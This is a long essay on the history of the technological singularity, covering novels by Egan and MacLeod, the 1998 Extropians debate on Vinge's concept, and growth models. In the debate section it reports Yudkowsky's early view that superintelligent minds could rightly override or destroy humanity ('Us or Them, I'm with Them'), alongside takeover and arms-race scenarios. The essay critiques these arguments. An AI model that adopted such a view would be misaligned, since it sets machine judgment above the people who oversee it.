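Before Yatima passes the test, the conceptory may stop the process at any sign of damage. Afterwards, the polis's software prevents anyone from altering Yatima's mind without consent. This is a much stronger protection than the good manners of Banks's Minds, but it also means that a citizen who goes mad may suffer for ages, too damaged to ask for help or even for death. Konishi's citizens have therefore told the conceptory to end doubtful cases early.

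This makes a single moment in a gradual process enormously important. Just before the last test, the orphan has friends, plays games and gets bored, but the conceptory could still legally delete it. The conceptory also cannot avoid the problem by predicting how a new seed will turn out. For most untested changes, a reliable prediction would require every computation involved in growing the mind, and so would create the mind.

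### The software citizens and the fleshers

Two groups remain outside Egan's polises. Gleisners are software minds that live in robot bodies, mostly in space. Fleshers live on Earth in biological bodies, and many have altered theirs so much that some can barely understand one another. The inhabitants of one settlement, in Atlanta, have altered themselves to form a chain of intermediate types who can translate between the extremes.

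In the first chapter, gleisners use a laser to divert an asteroid that might hit the Earth in 300,000 years. Polis citizens gather to watch, and one of them, Inoshiro, jokes that if the laser slips, the fleshers will die in pain but the citizens' backups would save them. The groups are at peace, and the gleisners guard against distant risks more carefully than any human government has, but almost all the danger falls on the people with bodies.

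Twenty-one years after Yatima's birth, astronomers learn that two colliding neutron stars are about to bathe the Earth in gamma rays. Yatima and Inoshiro borrow robot bodies to warn the fleshers and offer to turn them into software. Many suspect a trick. They can't check the astronomy themselves in time, and the only complete escape is to become like the people warning them. The polises will not force anyone to accept. Some fleshers agree, but the burst wrecks the Earth and, according to the *Egan, Greg* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, destroys the minority who preferred to stay in the flesh.

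Because the polises respect consent, they do not conquer the fleshers, but in this emergency they also cannot save many of them. More contact beforehand might have helped by giving the fleshers more reason to trust the warning.

### The Solar Union and the fast folk

In MacLeod's *The Stone Canal* (1996), a company uses uploads of dead people as forced labour in space. Other uploads run much faster than people, make themselves more intelligent and build a wormhole to a distant planet, New Mars, before losing touch with reality. The settlers on New Mars store these "fast folk" and are afraid to run them again. The settlers have no state and rely on private courts and competing defence companies. One of the main characters, a machine mind in a cloned human body, runs away from her owner and claims to own herself, so a court has to decide whether she can.

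Both kinds of politics appear in *The Cassini Division* (1998), set in the twenty-fourth century. Ericson (1998), reviewing the novel for a libertarian newsletter, describes the Solar Union as an anarcho-socialist society that covers all of the Earth except a few people who refuse to cooperate. Thirty billion people share its wealth without money. Danny Reviews' *The Cassini Division* points out that ageing has stopped, so many citizens still hold political views from the twenty-first century, and each society works partly because its members are used to it.

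The fast folk who stayed behind have transformed Jupiter. Publishers Weekly's *The Cassini Division* calls them "godlike, possibly insane former humans". According to *The Cassini Division, by Ken MacLeod*, they once broadcast viruses that disabled nearly all the computers on Earth. The Union now relies on mechanical devices that radio signals cannot infect. The Cassini Division, an elite military force, destroys anything that rises out of Jupiter's atmosphere. Its leaders, including the narrator, Ellen May Ngwethu, are also secretly preparing what HILOBROW's *Diamond Age 75 (53)* calls a pre-emptive strike on minds whose aims they cannot understand.

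Ellen justifies the plan with a doctrine called the true knowledge, according to which nobody has any rights beyond what their own power and their agreements with others give them. People cooperate because it benefits them, which is how the Union can be both generous and selfish. She also believes that uploads only imitate consciousness, and that destroying them would therefore not be murder.

Under the doctrine, power is the only source of rights, so Ellen could not call it wrong if the fast folk destroyed the Union as soon as they could. This makes a first strike look prudent to her, but it would also look prudent to the fast folk if they believed the same doctrine. When they finally make contact, they seem sane and friendly, and some of Ellen's colleagues want peace. In the end, the Division bombards Jupiter with comets. Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*,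 wrote that he had no idea whether Ellen had saved humanity, become "the biggest mass-murderer in history", or done both.

Shalizi's title comes from the joke in MacLeod's novel that the singularity is "the Rapture for nerds". Some Christians expect the Rapture to lift believers into heaven and leave everyone else behind. The joke works because both stories promise a chosen group eternal life after a sudden event in the near future. It is fair to warn that people who badly want to live forever may judge the evidence generously, but their motives don't count against the prediction itself, and in the novel the minds on Jupiter are real. MacLeod's socialists object that the fast folk seized their own heaven at everyone else's expense.

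### Scarcity, equality and unenhanced people

| Work | What is scarce | Who has power | People without enhancements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Schismatrix* | Living space, money and safety | Companies and rival lineages | Keep a refuge and the Earth |
| The Culture books | Almost nothing except a sense of purpose | Minds, with votes for everyone | Free to live as they like, but rare |
| "The Gentle Seduction" | Less and less | Individuals, who choose each change | Hardly appear |
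| *Diaspora* | Little inside the polises | Citizens, each over their own mind | Independent, but exposed to disaster |
| *The Cassini Division* | Little in the Union except security | The Union's people and the Division | Protected by force |

Abundance ends quarrels about goods in most of these societies, but not the struggle for control. Banks's Minds still plot a war, and the Solar Union still keeps a fleet beside Jupiter. Sterling's poorer societies have one advantage. No group can do without trade for long, so even very different lineages have a reason to deal with each other.

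People in both the Culture and the polises also remain equal in law despite large differences in ability, though for different reasons. In the Culture, equality depends on the attitude of the Minds, who could take away people's rights if that attitude changed. In Konishi, the software prevents citizens from rewriting one another. Egan's arrangement is safer, but it protects only those who live inside it. The fleshers have no comparable safeguard, and neither do the many civilisations that Contact decides to improve.

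## The Extropians and the 1998 debate on the singularity

Many of Vinge's most careful early critics shared his hopes for the future. In September 1998, they spent two weeks on the Extropians' email list discussing what he meant by the singularity and whether he was right.

### The Extropians and *The Spike*

The philosopher Max More and Tom Bell launched the journal *Extropy* in 1988, and the email list began in 1991. The name plays on entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. More's principles for the movement included boundless expansion, self-transformation and "spontaneous order", the idea that people cooperating freely, as in a market, do better than a central planner. He also co-founded the Extropy Institute, which *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) calls the first explicitly transhumanist organisation. Transhumanists want people to use technology to develop beyond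 their present biological form. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes the wider movement of the 1990s as "fractious" and "quasi-utopian".

The Australian writer Damien Broderick wrote about the singularity for general readers in *The Spike* (1997), one of the first books on the subject. The title refers to a graph of technical progress that climbs so steeply it looks like a spike. Broderick reported that some scientists expected the singularity around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020.

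*Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) includes a passage from a later edition that distinguishes the Spike from ordinary progress. Broderick argued that telephones and satellite navigation would improve life a little in a very poor country, but machines as clever as people would be a "grander jump". He did not expect the telephone network to "wake up" just because it had enough switches. Vinge had included a computer network waking up among his four routes to superhuman intelligence, though he counted the network's human users as part of it.

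### How Hanson organised the debate

Hanson thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to test any single claim. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did (Hanson, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). He limited each comment to 1,500 words (Hanson 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler were invited but did not comment, so the debate lacked the people whose work Vinge had used most. Vinge replied to every comment, and the open discussion ran from 6 to 19 September.

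Vinge began his replies by reducing his position to two points:

1. If technical progress continues for another few years, the creation of superhuman intelligence looks plausible.
2. Superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Neither point includes a speed for what happens afterwards. The participants also used the word "singularity" in different senses. Broderick's comment passed on three that Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, had identified:

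- **The Transcension.** People become something completely different and unknowable, by enhancing themselves or by becoming uploads.
- **The Inflexion Point.** Progress follows an S-shaped curve, and this is the moment when it stops speeding up and begins to slow down.
- **The Wall, or Prediction Horizon.** After this date, people can no longer predict or understand much of what happens.

Vinge said the Wall was part of what he had wanted to convey. The Inflexion Point is very different, because life after it would become steadily easier to predict. Another commentator, Peter McCluskey, also expected an S-shaped curve. He feared that the mathematical sound of "singularity" encouraged people to imagine a single vertical step, and he suggested calling it "the transcendence" instead. Vinge liked this name and agreed that the greatest weakness of "singularity" was that it suggests something becomes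 infinite.

### Whether people could understand posthumans

Vinge had described the singularity as "an opaque wall across the future" and said that people would understand posthumans no better than goldfish understand people. In earlier conversations, most of his critics had doubted that machines could reach human-level intelligence. He noticed that in 1998 they objected more often to his claim that people could not see past the singularity.

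Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, found three separate claims in Vinge's concept:

- **Verticality:** at some point, technology advances extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** somebody creates a superhuman mind.
- **Unpredictability:** beyond some point, people can predict nothing except perhaps what follows from the laws of physics.

Bostrom thought the first two claims could be true even if the third, that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, was false. He objected that if the third claim were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make that world turn out well. His objection shows that the claim is discouraging, but not that it is false.

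His better argument was to make predictions. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he thought part of their behaviour should be predictable from economics. The first prediction assumes that a superintelligence would want more matter and energy, which is likely for many goals but not for all. It also conflicts with Vinge's suggestion that alien civilisations seem absent only because they are too strange to interact with, since a sphere of colonised stars would be easy to notice.

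Bostrom also distinguished between predicting a world and being able to imagine it. Someone might correctly predict that posthumans would fill the universe with pleasure and still have no idea what that pleasure would feel like.

Hanson disputed the comparison with goldfish. He denied that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with each one incomprehensible to those a little below it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all. People have general language, which can express a vast range of ideas, and groups of people already understand things that no member understands alone. He expected our view of the future to fade gradually into "a fog of possibilities", not to stop at a wall. He added that even very stupid computer programs could understand most things explained to them in enough detail. This example is weak, because a program of the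 1990s could store a statement and draw simple conclusions from it without grasping much of what it meant.

Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He also said he had found a more level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. Hanson asked him to rebuke fans who used the word "unknowable" to shut down discussion. Vinge did not quite do so, but he wrote that if the takeoff was soft, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death".

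The programmer Hal Finney took up a similar comparison with insects. Finney (1998) wrote that insects probably understand nothing, so their failure to understand people proves little. But an insect's instincts contain a simple model of the world that works fairly well on people. A butterfly avoids large animals, which helps it escape people who want to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches live very successfully off human beings. People might likewise be able to predict the parts of posthuman behaviour that affect them most, without following posthuman thoughts.

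Finney's examples are all survivors, which makes the comparison too hopeful. Insects acquired their instincts over many generations of trial and error, and those instincts often fail when people do something new. Moths circle electric lamps, and mosquitoes had no instinct to avoid DDT. People meeting posthumans for the first time would not have had generations of trial and error to prepare them.

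Damien Sullivan, a regular on the list, went further than Hanson. He argued that a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation, so an open-minded person could eventually understand anything a Power could do. He compared the difference between a person and a superhuman mind to the difference between a small computer and a large one. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that carrying out a computation is not the same as understanding it. He imagined a process that needs at least a quintillion distinct states. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, so it could follow such a process one step at a time but never represent the whole.

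Yudkowsky was right that carrying out steps is different from understanding them, but size alone does not make something impossible to understand. A litre of air contains about 25,000 quintillion molecules, yet a few figures such as temperature and pressure describe most of what matters about it. Yudkowsky partly accepted this point. He thought the inner workings of superhuman minds would be incomprehensible, but he was willing to bet that their outward behaviour might follow a few simple rules.

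Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, pointed out that prediction does not require certainty. Nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would win the 1996 presidential election, but anyone who followed the campaign could give him a high probability. Nielsen suggested starting with what even a superintelligence cannot do, and gave three examples:

- According to Einstein's special relativity, a signal that travelled faster than light could also be sent into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible.
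- In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only basic quantum mechanics, which had been available since the 1920s.
- In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, a short description defines a gigantic logic circuit, and the task is to find its output. Nielsen wrote that no computer, ordinary or quantum, can solve it efficiently. For ordinary computers this is a theorem, but for quantum computers it was only a strong expectation in 1998.

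The second example is especially useful because it shows that people can discover new limits on future technology without new physics. But we can infer little about daily life among posthumans from any of the three. Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could predict their politics or economics, which are hard to forecast even for ordinary people. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could reach.

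By the time the open discussion began, Vinge had mostly retreated to the phrase "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson wrote that it was hard to object much to this, though he noticed that Vinge still liked to say "unknowable". Mike Lorrey, another member of the list, proposed replacing the image of a wall with that of a horizon, which recedes as people approach it. As people became more intelligent, they would see further, and the singularity would always lie ahead of them.

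Vinge agreed that a horizon might describe the experience of somebody becoming superhuman, but he thought the image suggests that they remain the same person throughout. A child could be described as merely an enhanced four-cell embryo, but the change is too large for that description to be much use.

### A surge or a hard takeoff

After Vinge softened his claim about understanding, Hanson saw timing as the main disagreement, because most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years of progress could produce superhuman machines and a world that is very hard to imagine. Vinge expected the machines within a few decades and that world within a few years after that.

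More questioned two assumptions behind this. One was that human-level AI would lead almost automatically to superintelligence. He did not doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but he pointed out that billions of human-level minds already existed, and cognitive scientists had not yet made themselves any cleverer. A faster mind would still have limited imagination and have to wait for experimental results. Alexander Chislenko, an AI theorist, made the same point about hardware. If programmers could model a small insect, a computer a million times more powerful would give them only "a lot of very fast insects".

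More also disputed the assumption that a superintelligence would transform the world within weeks. He argued that it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would be much slower. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with progress faster than ever but no sudden break. The novelist and physicist Gregory Benford added that nothing works perfectly, and that those who went ahead would still have to protect themselves from the envy of those left behind.

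Vinge replied to Benford that superhuman beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on anyone else. In reply to More, he repeated his comparison with evolution, which does not address More's point about experiments and organisations. The computer example is better evidence for a delay in a human economy than in one where machines also run the companies. Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about whether growth would explode, which the growth models of the time addressed in more detail.

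Yudkowsky, who turned 19 during the discussion, called More's doubt about superintelligence the best objection anyone had raised. His answer relied on a seed AI, a program that can improve its own design but may be far below human level. He described its progress in terms of power (the computing available to it), efficiency (how well it uses that power) and intelligence (the result). A more intelligent program can write better code for itself, which raises its efficiency and makes it more intelligent again.

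If each improvement is much smaller than the last, the program gets stuck at a "bottleneck". Beyond what Yudkowsky called the Transcend Point, each improvement leads to another that is at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going. He expected the main bottleneck to come early, when the program could tidy its code but did not understand its overall design. His example was EURISKO, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat's program, which revised its own rules of thumb but could not create new fields to work in. He thought a program that got past this stage would probably pass the human level without stopping.

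He gave two reasons for expecting no bottleneck at the human level:

- A machine with all human abilities would also have a computer's speed and accuracy. Yudkowsky imagined a combination of Kasparov and Deep Blue, a player who wonders how to get a queen to a certain square and examines a million moves in a fraction of a second. A programmer with similar advantages would write much better code than any person.
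- People have stayed at roughly the same level of intelligence, which might suggest a barrier there. But people do not wire their own brains. Genes and early development do that, so the human record says little about minds that can redesign themselves.

The first reason is strong, because it shows that a "human-level" machine would have some superhuman abilities from the start. The second removes evidence for a barrier but provides no evidence for a jump. Yudkowsky accepted that More might be right and that a program could get stuck at the human level, but he thought it would break through within ten years at most.

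He was much more confident in his own abilities. He thought he could build a superhuman AI within five years if he had a computer as powerful as the brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He had T-shirts that said "Singularity 2005", a date he called a target, not a prediction. He had written a long design document but had no working program, so his estimates were based mostly on faith in the design.

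On 15 September, Vinge ranked the possibilities from most to least likely, while calling it foolish to bet:

1. A very hard takeoff, in a system made of many small computers spread through the world.
2. No singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", the idea that people and their machines are merging into one global organism.

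Vinge gave no probabilities, so he may have thought his favourite had much less than an even chance. The first two possibilities, that the singularity arrives with hardly any warning and that it never arrives, are almost opposites. He had found hard takeoff plausible for years, but he also wrote that a soft one would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for it.

Metaman came from a 1993 book by Gregory Stock, and Vinge thought it would probably involve a very gentle takeoff. He recalled an audience member at a 1982 conference saying that this kind of singularity had happened centuries ago. Sullivan took a similar view. He wrote that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that a company's chief executive already makes decisions that depend on a superhuman amount of work by others. Direct links between brains might make such organisations more efficient, and an economist might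 notice only a modest rise in output. Sullivan's companies are superhuman in what they can make, but every idea in them still comes from an ordinary brain. Vinge was interested in what happens when some ideas come from minds beyond the ordinary human kind.

### Whether superintelligence would dominate

Nielsen thought Vinge had assumed that superintelligent machines would take control of everything people care about controlling. He doubted this, pointing out that the brilliant physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. A superintelligence might have no interest in running human affairs, or no talent for it. It might also use different resources than people do. People and bacteria could each be called the Earth's dominant species, and they share the planet because they mostly live in different ways.

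Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria and agreed that nobody had dominated them. He suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where information could move faster. But he warned that "second and third rate superhumans" might stay behind on Earth.

Bacteria are a poor analogy for people, because they survive human efforts to kill them by being tiny, numerous and quick to evolve. Bostrom later preferred to compare people with gorillas, according to The New Yorker. Gorillas are large, breed slowly and live on land that people want, and they are close to extinction although hardly anyone wishes them harm.

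Sandberg asked whether one group could use a new technology to rule everyone else. He called this a "dominant technology" and set out four conditions for it:

1. No other technology can stop it, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration.
2. Its owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone else from developing something similar.
3. The owner can detect such attempts.
4. The owner is clearly willing to use it, even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally.

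Nuclear weapons failed this test, since the United States could not stop others from building them. Sandberg expected superintelligence and nanotechnology to fail it too, because many groups would be working on them and rivals would have early versions of their own. A small group would also not have specialists in every field it needed. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep advancing on its own was between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy.

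He also thought inventions were spreading faster than before. Swedes had nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when only the rich had one, but by 1998 many ordinary people owned one.

Sandberg's conclusion depends on how fast the leader's technology improves. If a technology doubles in power every two years, a rival who is one year behind has about 70% of the leader's power. If it doubles every week, a one-year lead is 52 doublings, and the leader is several quadrillion times more powerful. His point about specialists is also weaker against a machine that can learn many specialities or copy itself. He was probably right about a soft takeoff, but his argument is less reassuring about a hard one. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent competitors after the singularity.

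Vinge's arms-race scenario shows that a technology can be dangerous even if it would never have given anyone control. In it, two countries are each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence will win forever, so they spy on each other with better and better tools and take enormous risks. Vinge thought this might be "a real extinction event". The race would happen even if Sandberg's four conditions were all false, as long as both governments believed they were true.

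### Park benches or the ultimate good

Bostrom argued that people trying to predict the world after the singularity should ask what the first superintelligence would want. Because people would build it, they could influence its goals. Unless they made a serious mistake, it would share its makers' goals and keep them. He rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being must rebel and choose something worthier, and thought such a tendency was at most a fact about human psychology.

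To show that intelligence does not guarantee sensible goals, he imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose is to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible. He considered such a mind plausible, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it.

Bostrom concluded that history might run on one of a few "tracks", each leading to a world that contains as much as possible of whatever the most influential people valued when superintelligence arrived. This assumes that these people agree on what they value and can give it to a machine without error. In Williams's novel about Prime Intellect, the programmer never wanted the world his machine created, which resulted from an ordinary attempt to make it protect people. Somebody could similarly build the machine with the park benches by carelessly describing a goal that sounded harmless.

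Yudkowsky took almost the opposite view. He told his readers that his first loyalty was to the singularity and not to humanity, and that if it came to "Us or Them, I'm with Them." His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Questions about right and wrong have true answers, like questions of fact.
2. Superintelligent minds would be better than people at finding those answers and acting on them.
3. People who do not know the ultimate good should therefore aim to create greater intelligence, as an interim goal.
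4. If such minds concluded that they should destroy humanity, they would have a reason so good that any person made equally intelligent would agree.

He therefore thought that giving an AI fixed goals was a terrible mistake. An order to serve humans would fail if the AI came to use "humans" to mean robots. He also thought fixed goals would not last, because a mind that keeps redesigning itself would notice that nothing justified them. He gave an 85% chance that rational goals would be certain to win beyond some level of intelligence. His preferred AI would start with only the interim goal and reason its way to the rest. If its reasoning went wrong, he expected the goal to lose its support and the AI to stop, while an AI with fixed goals would carry on.

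In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky admitted that he had no idea what the ultimate good was. People's fate would depend on whether superintelligent minds needed the atoms in human bodies, whether they valued people, and whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed the atoms and did not value people, he wrote, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions.

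Each step of his argument is open to doubt. If moral questions have no true answers, a cleverer mind has nothing to discover, and he conceded that in this case he could be "suicidally wrong". Even if they do, a mind could know what is right without wanting to do it. Bostrom's machine could understand every moral argument and go on making benches, because changing its goal would mean fewer benches. Yudkowsky supported his claim that fixed goals fade by noting that intelligent people often replace the goals evolution gave them. But evolution gave people many conflicting desires, and a machine with one goal might have nothing to weigh against it.

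These objections don't refute Yudkowsky's warning about shifting meanings, which shows a gap in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom mentioned serious mistakes as an exception, while Yudkowsky thought that anyone who tried to give an AI fixed goals would make such a mistake. Yudkowsky later stopped believing that a superintelligence would discover what is right. More and Vita-More reprinted eight of the 13 comments in their anthology, including Bostrom's but not Yudkowsky's.

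### The charge of disguised religion

Several commentators thought people were attracted to the singularity for the wrong reasons. More wrote that the idea combined the excitement of technology with Christian hopes of an apocalypse and a new age. Broderick wondered whether it was a kind of cargo cult, and called it a pity that Vinge's dates for the singularity were close to those that superstitious people proposed for the end of the world. Sandberg was most worried about the Transcension. He wrote that people end discussions by saying nobody can predict life after the singularity, much as believers say that something is God's will. He thought this also made the singularity seem like destiny, so people felt helpless.

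The novelist David Brin placed the singularity in a long tradition of bright people who put their faith in a single kind of knowledge. His examples were Marxism, Freud's psychology, eugenics, nuclear power in the 1950s and space colonies in the 1970s. He then said he believed a singularity was very likely, since "the alternative is simply too awful to accept." The only alternatives he saw were self-destruction and a retreat into a traditional society that discourages exploration. That is a good reason to hope for a singularity but not to expect one, and Brin had just warned against that kind of thinking.

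Vinge accepted part of the charge. He suspected he had come to the subject hoping logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs", and he thought any thinker who denies having a bias is deceiving himself. He found Brin's scenario of self-destruction quite plausible, and said it would explain the absence of visible aliens better than the singularity does.

Vinge was also suspicious of his own wish to agree with Yudkowsky's comment, which argued that the singularity was both good and almost inevitable. He pointed out that many of the most successful ideologies had combined these two claims, whether or not they were true. He added that the combination is sometimes true, and that the only remedy is to compare each scenario with events as they happen. This is a better defence than denying the resemblance to an ideology, because it gives a believer something to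 check.

### A concept too vague to test

By 11 September, Hanson was complaining that many people expected a big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. He had tried to hold everyone to Vinge's version, but they kept defending their own. Yudkowsky replied that Vinge was right but too abstract, so a real debate needed a specific model whose assumptions people could challenge. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's own model relied on assumptions too unusual to represent what Vinge meant. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was treating the singularity as an idea in Vinge's head.

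Yudkowsky later summed up the debate in a parody of the King James Bible, in which each person sees the singularity in terms of his own profession. The mathematician sees models breaking down, the economist sees a fast but ordinary revolution, and the cognitive engineer, Yudkowsky himself, sees intelligence tearing up the foundations of the world.

Mitchell Porter, one of the 13 commentators, had proposed listing every question on which the scenarios differed and drawing up a grid with one axis for each, so that any empty cell would show a future nobody had considered. Ten yes-or-no questions would produce 1,024 cells, so the grid would be better for revealing hidden assumptions than for choosing between futures. At the end of the fortnight, Porter joked that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin.

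Hanson gave up on 16 September, writing "O.K. Uncle" after Vinge said that his two points left the form of the posthuman world completely open. Hanson concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He thought Vinge had dramatic opinions about when this would happen and how fast things would then move, but that these were not part of the concept and Vinge was unwilling to defend them. Vinge had warned that teaching might make his replies slow or brief, as Hanson (1998) reported in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*.

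The complaint is a little unfair to Vinge's forecasts, which were more specific than his definition. He had given a range of dates, and his replies listed signs to watch for. One was lasting unemployment caused by technology, rather than jobs moving from one industry to another. Another was that the best research organisations would no longer be short of scientists and engineers. He also expected that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful computer systems might be easier to describe in biological terms than in engineering terms.

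Anyone could check these signs, but Vinge could have been wrong about all of them without giving up either of his two points. Hanson's criticism applies best to the second point. Vinge offered no way to measure how understandable an advance is, so it is hard to say what evidence would have counted against him.

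## Growth models of the singularity, 1985 to 1999

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open how long each machine would need to design a better one. Between 1985 and 1999, Ray Solomonoff, Yudkowsky, Moravec and Hanson tried to calculate the timing. Several of their models reach infinity at a definite date. Whether a model does so depends mostly on how much harder each improvement is than the last.

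### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning, published the earliest of these models. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, divided the history of AI into seven milestones:

- **A:** the Dartmouth summer meeting of 1956, where modern AI research began.
- **B:** a general theory of problem solving, which he expected in 1 to 50 years, and most probably in 2 to 25.
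- **C:** a machine that can usefully work on improving itself.
- **D:** a machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns.
- **E:** a machine that solves problems about as well as a person in fields such as mathematics and science.
- **F:** a machine with about the capacity of all computer scientists together.
- **G:** a machine with many times that capacity.

He thought C and D might come as little as five or ten years after B, and E a few years after that. Building the ten thousand copies needed for F would take about another ten years.

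Solomonoff used two equations to estimate how long the last step would take. The variable c is the size of the research community, including machines, scaled so that the human community alone is 1. The variable x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. R is the yearly spending on machines, with R = 1 enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community each year at the starting price.

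1. dc/dt = Rx. The community grows by the amount of computing power that the money buys.
2. d(ln x)/dt = Ac. Computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community.

The cost of computing was halving every four years with human researchers alone, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. The second equation can be written dx/dt = Acx. Dividing it by the first gives dx/dc = Ac/R, so x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/2R. Substituting this into the first equation gives dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

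Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so a community twice the size grows four times as fast. Growth of this kind reaches infinity at a definite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". He put it 4.62 years after the start for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. An exact solution makes each time about a tenth of a year shorter. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long, because computing keeps getting cheaper.

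Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then, but about $100 million in 2025 if the cost halved every four years. Spending $10 million a year from 2025, a tenth of that cost (R = 0.1), would put the infinity point in about 2036.

Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually show where the equations stop being valid, but he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Even this is a bold claim, because his model reaches hundredfold growth only about six weeks before the infinity point, when the cost of computing has to halve every two weeks. Chip factories could hardly keep up with that pace, even if researchers might think fast enough.

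A community a hundred times larger would produce a century's worth of inventions in a year. Solomonoff hoped the machines could explain the inventions, and wrote that people would be foolish to use a technology that nobody could understand.

### Yudkowsky's recursive Moore's law

Yudkowsky used a simpler argument in a dispute with Hanson on the Extropians' list in November 1996. He had written that smarter beings would be better at inventing still smarter ones, so that everything would go to infinity. Hanson objected that the task might get harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky (1996) answered that "all you need is recursive Moore's Law".

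He assumed that researchers double the speed of computers every two years. If the researchers are themselves programs, each doubling also makes them work twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. The doublings take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 years and so on, which sums to 4, so computing power becomes infinite four years after machines match human researchers.

Two days later, he announced the essay "Staring into the Singularity" in a message headed *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). The essay contains a version of the same series and dates human-equivalent computers to around 2035 if progress continued at the old rate.

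The sum is correct, but the model assumes that only thinking takes time. After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times faster and about 34 hours from infinite speed. The researchers then have 17 hours to design the next generation of chips, manufacture them and move themselves onto the new machines.

Hanson also objected that computer power is not the same as intelligence, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that computer power would keep doubling every two "subjective" years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. Lorrey (1996) quoted both objections in his own contribution.

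### When each doubling is harder than the last

Hanson gave no figures for his objection that improvements might get harder, but a small change to Yudkowsky's series shows its effect. If each doubling needs k times as much work as the one before, and the researchers are twice as fast each time, then each doubling takes k/2 times as long as the last. The total time in years is 2 + 2(k/2) + 2(k/2)² + …, which sums to 2/(1 − k/2) if k is below 2.

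| k | Length of the first four doublings, in years | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Never, because growth stays exponential |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.13, 3.91 | Never, because growth slows down |

Diminishing returns alone therefore do not rule out an explosion. Each doubling can be 50% harder than the last and the series still reaches infinity in finite time. But Yudkowsky was wrong to say that recursive Moore's law would outrun any task, however fast its difficulty grew. It does not if each doubling is at least twice as hard as the last (k ≥ 2).

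Nobody in the debate had measured k. In September 1998 Hanson called Yudkowsky's essay the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, and tried to compare it with history. He noted that the number of people working on computer hardware had grown over the previous half-century without progress speeding up in proportion. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers the next year would halve the doubling time, and asked whether anyone had figures. His observations are good evidence against k = 1, but too rough to show whether k is above or below 2.

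Yudkowsky replied the same day that the series was meant to illustrate positive feedback and was not a plausible scenario. He thought it was pessimistic in one respect, because its machines get faster but never more intelligent. By 2001 one reader had calculated that the curve would go vertical in March 2004, and Yudkowsky told him that the series "was a metaphor, not a projection". He said the rise could begin only once AIs matched human researchers, and he expected it to take weeks after that.

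A later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, explains why ordinary computers had not already started the process. It estimates that giving engineers at the chip maker Intel much older or much newer computers would change an 18-month doubling time by only about a month. The engineers used computers, but computing power was not what limited their work.

### Moravec's equations

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced the separate doublings with continuous growth. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of its computers, and assumed that V = exp(W). Each addition to knowledge then multiplies the speed, as when one invention halves the work a program has to do and another doubles the number of circuits on a chip. He chose units that remove all the constants and considered three cases:

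| Who adds to knowledge | Equation | Computer speed |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | dW/dt = 1 | V = exp(t), an ordinary Moore's law |
| Computers alone | dW/dt = V | V = −1/t, infinite at t = 0 |
| People and computers | dW/dt = 1 + V | V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1), infinite at t = 0 |

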